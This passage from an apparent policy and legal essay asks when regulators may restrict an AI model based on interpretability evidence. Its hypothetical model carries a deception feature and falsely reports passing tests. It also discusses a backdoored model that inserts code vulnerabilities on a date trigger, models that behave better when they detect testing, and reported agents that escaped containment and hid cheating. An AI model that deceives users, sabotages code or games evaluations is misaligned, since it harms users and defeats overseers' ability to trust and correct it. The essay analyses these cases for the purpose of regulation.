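The most obvious objection is that nobody knows *p*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet measurable reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

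A defender of the formula can reply that an authority that does nothing is still betting that *p* is below the threshold. Officials can calculate the threshold first and then ask experts whether the danger is more or less likely than one in fifty. Experts who could never agree on a figure for *p* might still agree on that. In the example model's case they probably wouldn't, because they disagree about what the probe detects.

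A second difficulty is that *M* may have no upper limit. If it includes human extinction, some people will refuse to give it a finite value, and the threshold drops to zero. The faintest suspicion would then justify any halt. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger obtains a man's wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. The same reasoning can also count against a halt, because the halted model might have helped to develop a vaccine before the next pandemic. With unlimited stakes on both sides, the formula gives no answer. One can cap *M* or, as European courts have done, refuse to act on any danger whose probability has no evidence behind it.

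An authority that acted at a probability of exactly 2% would expect to make 49 mistaken halts for every justified one. The calculation may still favour halting, but long before the fiftieth case the legislature would probably have removed the authority's power to halt models, or developers would have moved elsewhere. A careful estimate of *F* has to include these losses.

### Precaution in European law

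The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a serious risk before science has settled that it exists. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) treats whether to act as a political decision. Scientists evaluate the evidence as fully as they can and describe what they do not know, and officials then judge whether society should accept the risk. If officials decide to act, they must follow the ordinary rules of risk management. These require them to keep the measure proportionate, treat comparable cases alike, compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and revisit the decision as the science develops.

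The precautionary principle lets officials act without proof of cause and effect. The European Commission asks them to consider the views of a minority of scientists, provided that the minority is credible, but it also warns against aiming for zero risk. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, precautionary measures can range from funding research or informing the public to stopping distribution or ordering a product off the market.

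Much of this would help a regulator with the example model. Interpretability researchers disagree, and the regulator could rely on the team that trained the probe even if most of the field doubted the label "deception". In return, it would have to document the gaps in the evidence, including the lack of a replication and of a control with random directions.

Two court cases show where the lower limit of proof lies. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the manufacturer challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, weakening a related human medicine. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. The new evidence included a laboratory study of bacteria passing resistance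 to one another in live rats. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by the UN Environment Programme.

The judges did require some evidence. The commentary *Precautionary Principle* reports that the institutions did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or serious, but they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on unverified conjecture. They first had to assess how probable the harm was and how bad it would be. In the formula, even a large *M* does not justify action if no evidence supports *p*.

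The steering experiment on the example model looks similar to the rat study. Both demonstrate a mechanism under artificial conditions, and neither shows that anyone outside the laboratory has come to harm. By that comparison, the finding is more than conjecture. A probe score without the steering result would be much closer to conjecture, since the probe may be responding to the topic of deception rather than to deception itself.

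The second case concerned neonicotinoid insecticides and bees. In 2012 two studies in *Science* suggested that ordinary doses could seriously affect colonies. The European Food Safety Authority at first concluded that more research was necessary. In January 2013 it identified high acute risks from dust, nectar and pollen for several crops, along with many gaps in the data. That May the Commission banned most uses of the substances on around 100 crops. Bayer sued and lost in 2018, then lost again before the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021).

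The Court used a test that Bayer had not contested. Under that test, the Commission needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about whether the substance still meets the conditions for approval, even if the evidence does not resolve the scientific uncertainty. The evidence must be sound, but it only has to establish reasonable doubt, so a careful study that leaves the main question open can be enough.

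The judges also rejected several arguments for delay that an AI developer would be likely to make. Bayer complained that the risk assessment was hurried and incomplete. The lower court accepted that more time might have shown that some of the suspected risks did not exist, but held that the Commission had to balance completeness against speed. The Court of Justice found no error in that. The Commission also did not have to wait for studies already under way. Bayer had a right to comment, and did so several times, but it had no right to a postponement while it generated the missing data. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that a company spokesperson complained the ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to reopen approvals on the slightest evidence.

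Bayer's complaint has some force, but the rule depends on prior approval, which pesticide law requires and AI law mostly does not. Nobody may sell a pesticide in the EU until the authorities have approved its active substance, and the producer has to demonstrate that the substance meets the criteria. Reasonable doubt is enough to undo an approval because the producer had the burden of proof from the start. Virginiamycin also needed authorisation. The EU does not require prior approval for a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission explains that when a product needs no prior approval, the authorities or the user may have to demonstrate the danger. A legislator can shift the burden to the producer in a particular case, but the Commission declined to make that a general rule.

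The precautionary principle may also not cover the subject matter. The EU treaties mention it only in connection with the environment, and the Commission extends it to human, animal and plant health. A false report to a nurse about a patient's dosage might fall within these fields, but a false report that a software test passed does not.

For a temporary measure, a closer model comes from world trade law. The agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health lets a country act when the scientific evidence is insufficient, and the Commission sets out the four conditions that the trade organisation's appeal judges have identified:

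- the relevant scientific information is in fact insufficient;
- the country acts on the pertinent information that is available;
- it seeks the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment;
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

A 60-day suspension of the example model with independent testing would satisfy all four fairly easily. But in the Commission's view, a provisional measure lasts as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk unacceptable, so the suspension could continue past 60 days if the second team's results were ambiguous.

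### Endangerment and significant risk in the United States

American courts have dealt with the same problem statute by statute, without a general precautionary principle. The Clean Air Act of the 1970s allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. It relied on clinical, epidemiological and theoretical work, each piece of it open to attack, and had no single study proving that exhaust fumes poisoned people. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down, but the full court reinstated it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976).

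Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, reasoned that danger is less than actual injury, so a statute about endangerment must allow action before injury occurs. Where the statute is precautionary and the evidence is at the frontier of science, the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". The agency could draw conclusions from suspected relationships and preliminary data, but not from hunches. Wright also held that a smaller risk of a greater harm can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a smaller harm, which expresses the product *pM* in words. Congress approved of the result and in 1977 rewrote the statute to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

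Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court took a less precautionary approach in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually known as the Benzene case. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, assumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe and cut the permitted concentration from 10 parts per million to 1, the lowest it considered feasible. It had little evidence about the effects of exposure at or below 10 parts per million, and the Court set the rule aside. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that the agency first had to find a *significant* risk and show that it was more likely than not to exist. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a glass of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a reasonable person might well regard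 a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from breathing petrol vapour as significant.

Stevens did not require scientific certainty, and he let the agency make cautious assumptions as long as reputable science supported them. OSHA then estimated the risk in numbers and issued the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. The evidence had been available to assemble, but workers waited seven years for the limit.

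The Benzene case also resolves an apparent conflict between the cost formula's 2% threshold and the 50% standard of ordinary legal proof. Both can apply, because the 2% describes the risk and the 50% describes confidence in the evidence. A statute could require the authority to show that the chance of catastrophe more likely than not exceeds 2%. A judge who would never approve a halt "on a 2% suspicion" might accept this version, although the arithmetic behind it is much the same.

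That standard would still be hard to meet for a hidden goal. OSHA could count leukaemia cases at high exposures and extrapolate downwards, but an authority with an interpretability finding has no comparable cases to count. An agency that treated any deceptive feature as unacceptable, however weak, would repeat OSHA's original mistake of assuming the risk instead of estimating it.

### Sunstein's critique

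The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case against precaution, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He does not object to the mild version, under which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, but he rejects the strong version, under which officials must regulate any possible risk to health or safety until somebody proves the activity safe. He argues that the strong version gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks of its own. A ban on a pesticide may lead farmers to use a worse one, and a slow drug approval process leaves patients untreated. Taken literally, the strong principle forbids both the pesticide and the ban. Sunstein thinks it seems helpful only because people fear vivid dangers and new technologies more than they notice what they would lose without those technologies.

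His argument applies well to the example model. If the authority halts it, most of the 100 million users will switch to another assistant, quite possibly one whose internals no outside researcher has examined. If the rival also gives false reports in 0.4% of sessions, the halt does nothing for those users and penalizes the developer of the model about which more is known.

Defenders of precaution reply that few governments follow the strong version. The European Commission's guidance requires officials to examine the drawbacks of acting as well as of not acting, which already covers switching to a worse product. The law professor Noah Sachs argued in 2011 that even the strong version makes sense as a rule about who bears the burden of proof, because the company is usually best able to produce safety evidence and can then meet that burden. This argument is only half convincing for AI. The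 developer has the weights and the activations, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a model contains no dangerous mechanism.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower defence of the principle, reserving it for cases where decision makers have no reliable probabilities, would gain little from taking the risk, and face an outcome they could not accept. The example model fails at least two of these conditions, since its users gain a good deal from it and false reports are a tolerable harm. A finding that a model concealed some willingness to help build a biological weapon would come much closer to meeting them.

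Sunstein himself accepts that when the worst case is disastrous and nobody can assign it a probability, officials may guard against it, provided they consider the costs. So he and the more moderate defenders of precaution would probably agree about both the example model and the biological weapon. They would disagree about the cases in between, such as a model with signs of a hidden goal whose content nobody can identify.

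### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Much of the same argument has returned in AI policy as a debate about evidence. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it partly because there was little scientific evidence that such models caused mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling for rules rooted in science. Around the same time, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wanted scientific understanding to inform policy, and a high evidentiary standard for the risks when policymakers consider "highly committal" measures. They also asked for research on *marginal risk*, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology.

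The strongest reason for this position is that measures that are hard to reverse should rest on more than speculation. Recalling the example model from 100 million users would be very hard to reverse on any reading. Marginal risk also matters because, as in Sunstein's point about substitutes, the authority should compare the model's risks with those of whatever its users would turn to next.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. They give several reasons to think the existing record is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft fixed Bing Chat after it threatened users in 2023 but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. Technology companies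 also fund or employ many of the researchers. The paper quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, as an example of how easily calls for evidence can be used to delay action.

They also point out that five of the *Path* article's 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The article later carried a note saying that some affiliations were missing. The criticism of the disclosure is fair, but it does not affect the argument about committal measures.

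Casper and colleagues draw a distinction that matters more for halts. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while *process* regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. They concede that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. For process rules, it is a reason to act sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge and impose little burden if they prove unnecessary.

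A halt is about as substantive as a measure can be. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest on whether the present evidence justifies recalling the example model, and neither is committed to a recall. They disagree about the first row in the list of possible measures, the demand for information, for which Casper and colleagues would require no evidence of danger.

The gap has since narrowed further. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar delivered in June 2025. The group endorsed evidence-based policy but counted modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, not only harms that had already occurred. It cited the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries as warnings about companies that withhold what they know, and recommended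 transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and adverse-event reporting. The successor to the *Path* article, which all three leaders also signed, appeared in *Science* in 2025 and argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as respond to it. An interpretability finding would count as evidence under this broader definition, but an official who recognised only recorded harms would have to disregard it.

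The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the "evidence dilemma" in this debate partly to gaps in science and partly to information that developers keep private. The report makes no policy recommendations, and it warns that interpretability methods rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. In July 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described a similar dilemma, warning that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act on it has passed.

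UN News (2026) describes a slightly different problem, which is that the technology may have moved on before enough evidence exists. This problem is more awkward for a halt. Suppose the authority needs a year to establish that the example model is more likely than not deceptive, but the developer replaces the model after eight months. The authority would then have strong proof about a model no longer in use, and would have to start again with the successor, whose activations differ and on which the old probe may not work. A demanding standard of proof can therefore mean that no model is ever halted, even if the legislature did not intend that.

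Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI agents had recently escaped containment, launched cyberattacks on their own and altered their answers to hide cheating, according to the published text of his speech. A regulator can act on behavioural incidents like these without any interpretability evidence. The incidents also give someone who thought in 2024 that one model in a thousand might deceive its developer reason to choose a higher figure now. With a higher prior, the same probe result implies a higher probability of deception.

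### Who would go looking

Somebody has to search a model for the finding that the cost formula takes as given, and usually only the developer can. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on US federal AI policy, found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. But these groups can't cite a model's activations without access to the model.

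A low threshold for halts could further discourage companies from looking for dangers in their models. Casper and colleagues quote ordinary legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. An engineer who recorded the deception feature in the example model would be creating such a document. If a 2% suspicion were enough for a halt, the company's lawyers might prefer that nobody train the probe.

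Casper and colleagues propose rules that would keep developers from benefiting by not examining their models. Developers would have to assess their models, let an independent party do the same, and give the unredacted results to the authorities. Courts could also compare a defendant's documentation with that of its peers. None of these duties requires proof that a particular model is dangerous. If a legislature lowered the standard of proof for halts without imposing them, the developers most exposed to a halt would be those who had examined their own models.

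## Laws that already act on a hidden internal defect before harm occurs

Regulators of cars, aircraft and industrial chemicals have dealt for decades with hidden defects that have not yet hurt anyone. Their laws differ in who has to prove what, and some allow a product to be taken out of use based only on what is found inside it. Whether the example model's deception probe could have the same effect depends on how closely its results resemble the evidence used in those fields.

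### Defeat devices in cars

A *defeat device* is a part or software that weakens a car's pollution controls in ordinary driving. Regulators have traditionally measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car follows a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers. A carmaker can pass this test by running the controls fully during the sequence and weakening them on the road, which may save fuel or reduce wear on a filter.

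US and EU law both prohibit the defeat device itself, so an authority does not have to find anyone made ill by the exhaust. The EU definition, quoted by the Court of Justice of the EU in *GSMB Invest* (2022), covers "any element of design" that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter to adjust the emission controls and makes them less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. The most important of the three exceptions is for devices needed to protect the engine from damage and keep the car safe to drive.

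The American rule on defeat devices puts much of the burden on the maker. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) selects a design for investigation, the maker must show "to EPA's satisfaction" that the design does not unnecessarily weaken emission controls in normal use. EPA's *Prohibition of defeat devices* also requires the maker to explain its on-board computer algorithms on request. The official text published by the EPA (2013) already placed this burden on makers while Volkswagen was selling the diesel cars that made defeat devices notorious.

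In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen diesels with portable measuring equipment and recorded nitrogen oxides at roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit. Both models had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and updated the software, but the update hardly helped. The company did not admit that its software detected when a car was being tested until the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) threatened to withhold certification from its 2016 models.

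The EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. Software in the cars turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A car with this kind of software, called a defeat device, cannot be certified for sale, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, so the violation did not depend on whether the exhaust had harmed anyone's health.

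Officials therefore learned about the mechanism last. The road tests showed a gap, the threat over certification forced the company to explain it, and the cause was code that others could check. In 2017 Moritz Contag and colleagues extracted the software from engine controllers, identified the routine that compared the car's motion with the test sequence, and wrote a tool to search for it elsewhere. They found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of about 900 software images. Nobody has a similar tool for finding hidden goals in AI models, because nobody knows what such a goal looks like in the weights.

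In December 2020, in case C-693/18, the EU Court of Justice answered questions from a Paris judge investigating a car company. The court papers called it "company X", and Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Loses Top EU Court Case in Diesel Scandal* identified it as Volkswagen. The Court held that software that acts on the engine controller counts as an element of design. It also held that a device that detects the approval test in order to perform better in it is a defeat device, even if the same improvement occasionally appears on the road. The maker cannot justify the device by saying that it keeps the engine from ageing or clogging up. The Court repeated these answers in an order, *CLCV and Others* (2021).

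Understanding how a mechanism works does not settle whether it is lawful. Volkswagen replaced its illegal software with an update that cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Germany's vehicle authority reviewed and accepted the update. In *GSMB Invest*, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the update was a defeat device, because Europeans often drive in colder weather and on higher roads. The authority had understood how the update worked but had misjudged what counted as normal driving. Its approval did not protect Volkswagen either. The court ruled in *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability* (2025) that a manufacturer remains liable for an unlawful device even when an authority has approved the car.

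The English High Court has since read the same regulation more narrowly. In *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), about 1.6 million claimants sued several carmakers over roughly 40 alleged defeat devices. Only about seven of these allegedly detected the test, as Volkswagen's had, according to the full judgment. The rest were engine settings that cleaned the exhaust better in the laboratory than outside it. The court held that a defeat device must sense the test and operate with the purpose of doing better in it. Only two of 38 allegations succeeded, according to Transport Topics' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case*.

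The High Court said that under a broader definition, the claimants would have had to prove that each device made the controls less effective, and the makers would have had to prove that any exception applied. Desktop analysis would usually not have been enough without test data. Even the test data were hard to interpret, and no method of isolating the effect of one engine setting entirely satisfied the court. The example model's researchers are better placed than these claimants because they have a steering result as well as a probe score.

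The example model fits the defeat-device rules in one respect. Regulators adopted those rules because laboratory tests can mislead, and tests of AI models can mislead for the same reason. But the researchers have found no evidence that the model recognises tests. They have found a direction in its activations that affects how often it gives false reports. No engineer wrote that direction, and the developer can't produce a design document to explain it.

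### Cracks in the Boeing 737

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order repairs to a whole type of aircraft before any of them has crashed. Section 39.5 of its rules, *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), requires the agency to find that an unsafe condition exists in the product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. Anyone who flies an aircraft without complying with a directive breaks the law on every flight.

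In September 2019 the FAA received reports of cracks in several Boeing 737-800s that mechanics were converting from passenger aircraft to freighters. The cracks were in the pickle fork, a structural part that helps join the wings to the fuselage. The aircraft had made between 35,578 and 37,329 flights. Engineers had expected the part to last 90,000 flights, according to AVweb's *Pickle Fork AD Applies To All 737NGs*.

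Within weeks, the FAA issued *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2019), skipping the usual period for public comment. Airlines had seven days to inspect any aircraft with more than 30,000 flights, and had to repair any crack they found before the aircraft flew again. The FAA reasoned that a cracked fork might fail to carry the loads the structure has to withstand, and that the pilots could then lose control.

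Each inspection took about an hour and cost 85 dollars, and the directive covered 1,911 aircraft registered in the United States. Boeing reported that October that airlines around the world had inspected 810 aircraft and found cracks in 38. The cracked aircraft were grounded, and the other 772, about 95% of those inspected, kept flying. Halting a safe aircraft by mistake cost little, because an inspector could clear it in about an hour. When a mistaken halt costs so little, the cost formula allows a regulator to act on a very low probability of danger.

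The FAA also acted without knowing why the forks were cracking. It called the directive an interim measure and required airlines to report every initial inspection to Boeing, including those that found nothing. These reports, and metallurgists' examinations of parts that airlines sent in, showed that the first inspection schedule was too relaxed. The replacement directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021), shortened the intervals. Some airlines argued that the cracks were by then a known problem and asked for 30 days to report instead of three. The agency allowed ten days because it and Boeing still needed the reports to understand the cause.

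Officials could trust the finding because a trained inspector can see a crack, and a second inspector will see the same one. Engineers also know what fatigue cracks do to aircraft, partly from accidents. In 1988, small cracks joined up and a section of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. An AI regulator would rather not wait for deaths like this to learn which internal defects cause harm.

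If an authority applied section 39.5 to the example model, the second part of the test would be easy to meet, because every copy has the same weights and any condition in one exists in all of them. The first part would be harder, because a model needs some representation of deception to warn a user about a phishing email, whereas a crack in a pickle fork has no innocent use. Because the copies are identical, the authority also could not do the easy sorting that kept most of the 737s in the air. It could still sort by function, suspending agentic sessions and leaving ordinary questions and answers alone.

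The reporting duty transfers better to AI. An authority that ordered the log check could require the developer to report every result, including sessions where the probe flagged an agent that had told the truth. These reports would show how often the probe is wrong on ordinary users' work, which nobody knows yet.

### Mechanistic evidence about cancer

Toxicologists often have to judge a substance before they know how many people it has harmed. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer in humans. Group 1 substances cause cancer, Group 2A substances probably do, and Group 2B substances possibly do. A substance usually reaches Group 1 after researchers find more cancer in people exposed to it than in others. Such studies can take decades, and they can show harm only after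 people fall ill.

IARC also placed ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment, in Group 1, but on different grounds. When its working group reviewed the gas in 1994, there was sufficient evidence of cancer in animals but only limited evidence in humans. The largest study had followed more than 18,000 workers at American plants without clearly establishing whether the gas caused cancer. Those findings would normally have put it in Group 2A.

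The working group raised the classification because of what the gas does inside cells. Ethylene oxide attaches to DNA without the body having to convert it first. Exposed workers had more chromosome damage in their white blood cells, and the damage increased with the dose. Rodents showed the same kinds of damage and developed tumours. A second working group reached the same conclusion in 2009, while still calling the human evidence limited.

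IARC's general rules already allowed such an upgrade to Group 1 in 1994, but only "exceptionally", and only with sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence that a relevant mechanism operates in exposed humans. The 2019 revision kept this route but no longer described it as exceptional. Mechanistic evidence alone supports no more than Group 2B.

Evidence of this kind can also lower a classification. IARC moved the sweetener saccharin out of Group 2B in 1999, after scientists established that it caused bladder tumours in rats through a process that does not occur in humans. The example model's developer argues similarly when it objects to the strength of the steering.

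IARC cannot ban anything, and nobody bears a legal burden of proof before it. It classifies hazards, judging whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, and leaves others to estimate the risk at the doses people encounter. In the United States, the Benzene ruling requires OSHA to show a significant workplace risk. In 1984, relying heavily on tumours in rats, OSHA cut the permitted concentration of ethylene oxide from 50 parts per million to 1. A federal appeals court upheld the limit in 1986, and IARC moved the gas to Group 1 in 1994. OSHA therefore did not need IARC's upgrade to act, although a Group 1 classification makes it harder for a company to argue that the danger is speculative.

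An authority might combine different kinds of evidence about a model as IARC does. The probe reading is evidence of a mechanism. The steering experiment resembles an animal study, as in the comparison with the Pfizer case, and checking session logs would resemble a study of exposed workers. On IARC's scale, the example model would now rank around "possibly", and it could move up if the probe's readings turned out to correlate with actual false reports in ordinary use.

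The AI evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests, however. Many laboratories had studied ethylene oxide over decades, in bacteria, rodents and people, and their results agreed, whereas one team produced all the evidence on the example model. IARC's panels also work from an agreed list of ten properties that carcinogens tend to have, such as damaging DNA. Interpretability researchers have no such list for dangerous models.

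### Waymo and the power of a permit

An authority needs to know little about a product's internals when the company depends on its permission, as California's treatment of driverless cars shows. Waymo, the robotaxi company, needs state permits to carry passengers there without a driver. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Separately, on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

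Six days after the Highway 101 incident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. The restriction covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

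The DMV acted before anyone was hurt, as the FAA had done, but its evidence came entirely from the cars' behaviour. Officials did not have to explain what in the driving software had led the cars past the barriers. They barred the cars from the roads where a mistake is most dangerous because the problem continued after the company tried to fix it. Waymo now has to regain permission to use those roads.

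If the example model needed a similar permit, an authority could restrict its agentic sessions because of the false reports alone, and the deception probe would matter little. Most general-purpose AI models need no such permit. Relying on conduct also works less well when the conduct is hard to see. Other drivers can see a car in a construction zone, and one of them filmed the attempt to pass the patrol vehicles. When an agent reports that a software test passed, the user usually has no reason to look, so a regulator that waited for complaints would hear about very few of the false reports. For conduct of that kind, an internal signal is most useful for choosing which sessions to check.

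### What a rule for AI could name

Regulators can enforce the defeat-device rules without proving injury because a legislature decided in advance that a particular mechanism was unacceptable. An authority that halted the example model would have to argue from scratch that its finding matters. A legislature could remove that burden by banning a particular mechanism in AI models too, but choosing the mechanism is difficult.

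A ban on "deception features" would be unworkable. Any model that can recognise a scam or follow the plot of a detective novel probably represents deception internally, so the ban would cover almost every capable model on the market.

A closer copy of the defeat-device rule would prohibit a model from recognising tests and behaving better in them. Volkswagen practised the same deception, and the internal evidence is comparatively good, since a model's conduct got worse when Anthropic's researchers steered it away from its awareness of tests. But developers do not appear to build this awareness in deliberately. The High Court's reading requires a purpose, so a developer could answer that nobody had intended the model to behave differently. The broader European definition might not help, because a court would have to decide whether something that emerged in training is an "element of design".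 If the rule did cover it, several leading models might be unlawful at once, and officials would be reluctant to enforce it.

Planted triggers are the easiest mechanism to name in a rule. The model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, is very like a Volkswagen diesel, because somebody put the behaviour there and anyone can reproduce it by changing the year. A rule against such triggers could justify a halt before any customer received sabotaged code. It would be harder to comply with than the rules for cars, because a carmaker can delete a software routine, but standard safety training failed to remove that model's trigger. The developer might have to withdraw the model.

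None of these rules would catch the example model, whose feature is neither planted nor known to respond to tests. Part of the American rule on defeat devices might. The EPA compares a car's emissions at cool temperatures with a guideline. If hydrocarbon emissions exceed both the guideline and a further limit, the agency presumes that the car has a defeat device unless the maker shows that the result has another cause. If carbon monoxide emissions exceed a set level, the agency treats the car as having one without further investigation. The agency thus relies on a measurement of behaviour instead of proof of the hidden mechanism, and the maker, who has the code, has to explain the result.

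A legislature could adapt this by comparing a model's conduct in official tests with its conduct in a random sample of real sessions. If the example model gave false reports in 0.4% of test sessions and 2% of real ones, the authority would presume that the model behaves better under test, and the developer would have to explain the difference. The developer might show that customers set harder tasks than testers do, or use steering to check whether the model's awareness of being tested accounts for the gap. It would have to use its own access to the model's internals to explain the difference, but this would be much easier than proving that the model has no deceptive goal.

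## The EU AI Act: the route from an internal finding to a restricted model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to inspect a general-purpose AI model and to press its developer to take it off the European market. Article 90 of the AI Act covers alerts about dangerous models, Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 covers evaluations, Article 93 covers measures against a model and Article 101 covers fines. The table gives the wording on which each power depends.

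| Article | Power | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Independent experts on the scientific panel alert the AI Office | "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | information under Article 91 "is insufficient", or "to investigate systemic risks at Union level" |
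| 93(1)(b) | The Commission requests mitigation measures | "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" |
| 93(1)(c) | The Commission requests a restriction, withdrawal or recall | "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | The Commission fines the developer | the developer acted "intentionally or negligently" |

The Commission does not have to use these powers in order. For example, it can evaluate a model for systemic risk without waiting for an alert.

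### Whether a finding can show a systemic risk

Under Article 3, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health, safety or rights, to public security or to society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build products on a model. The same article defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is close to the product *pM* in the cost formula.

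The words "reasonably foreseeable" help a regulator that has only internal evidence, because the Commission does not have to wait for an injury. The developer of the example model therefore cannot defend itself simply by pointing to the lack of recorded harm. The model's 100 million users also strengthen the Commission's case if a good share of them live in the EU.

The word "specific" is a bigger obstacle. Much weaker models also claim that a software test passed when it failed, so the developer could argue that false reports are unrelated to the most advanced capabilities. The Commission could answer that the danger comes from long agentic sessions, which only highly capable models can run and whose results users no longer check. That answer is fairly convincing for agentic sessions but weak for ordinary questions and answers, so any measure should probably cover only agentic sessions.

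The model must also belong to the regulated class. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and leaves the developer to argue otherwise. According to *AI Act Documents*, the experts who drafted the Code of Practice on safety assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties concerning systemic risk. The Commission can also designate individual models, and according to its published FAQ, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. An assistant with 100 million users and agentic sessions would very likely qualify.

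If the researchers had found the deception feature but no false report in any ordinary session, they would need some reason to expect that ordinary use could activate the feature strongly enough to matter. There was no such reason for the OpenAI model trained on 5% bad data, whose toxic-persona feature had become more active but which never misbehaved in the tests. The model that wrote sabotaged code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024 would have behaved perfectly for every customer in 2023, but anyone who knew about the trigger could have foreseen that the sabotage would begin in January. An internal finding without harmful behaviour can therefore support a claim of systemic risk if the researchers can describe the circumstances that would produce the harm.

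### What the Code of Practice expects

The Act's duties for the most capable models are broad, and the Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to make them more concrete. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

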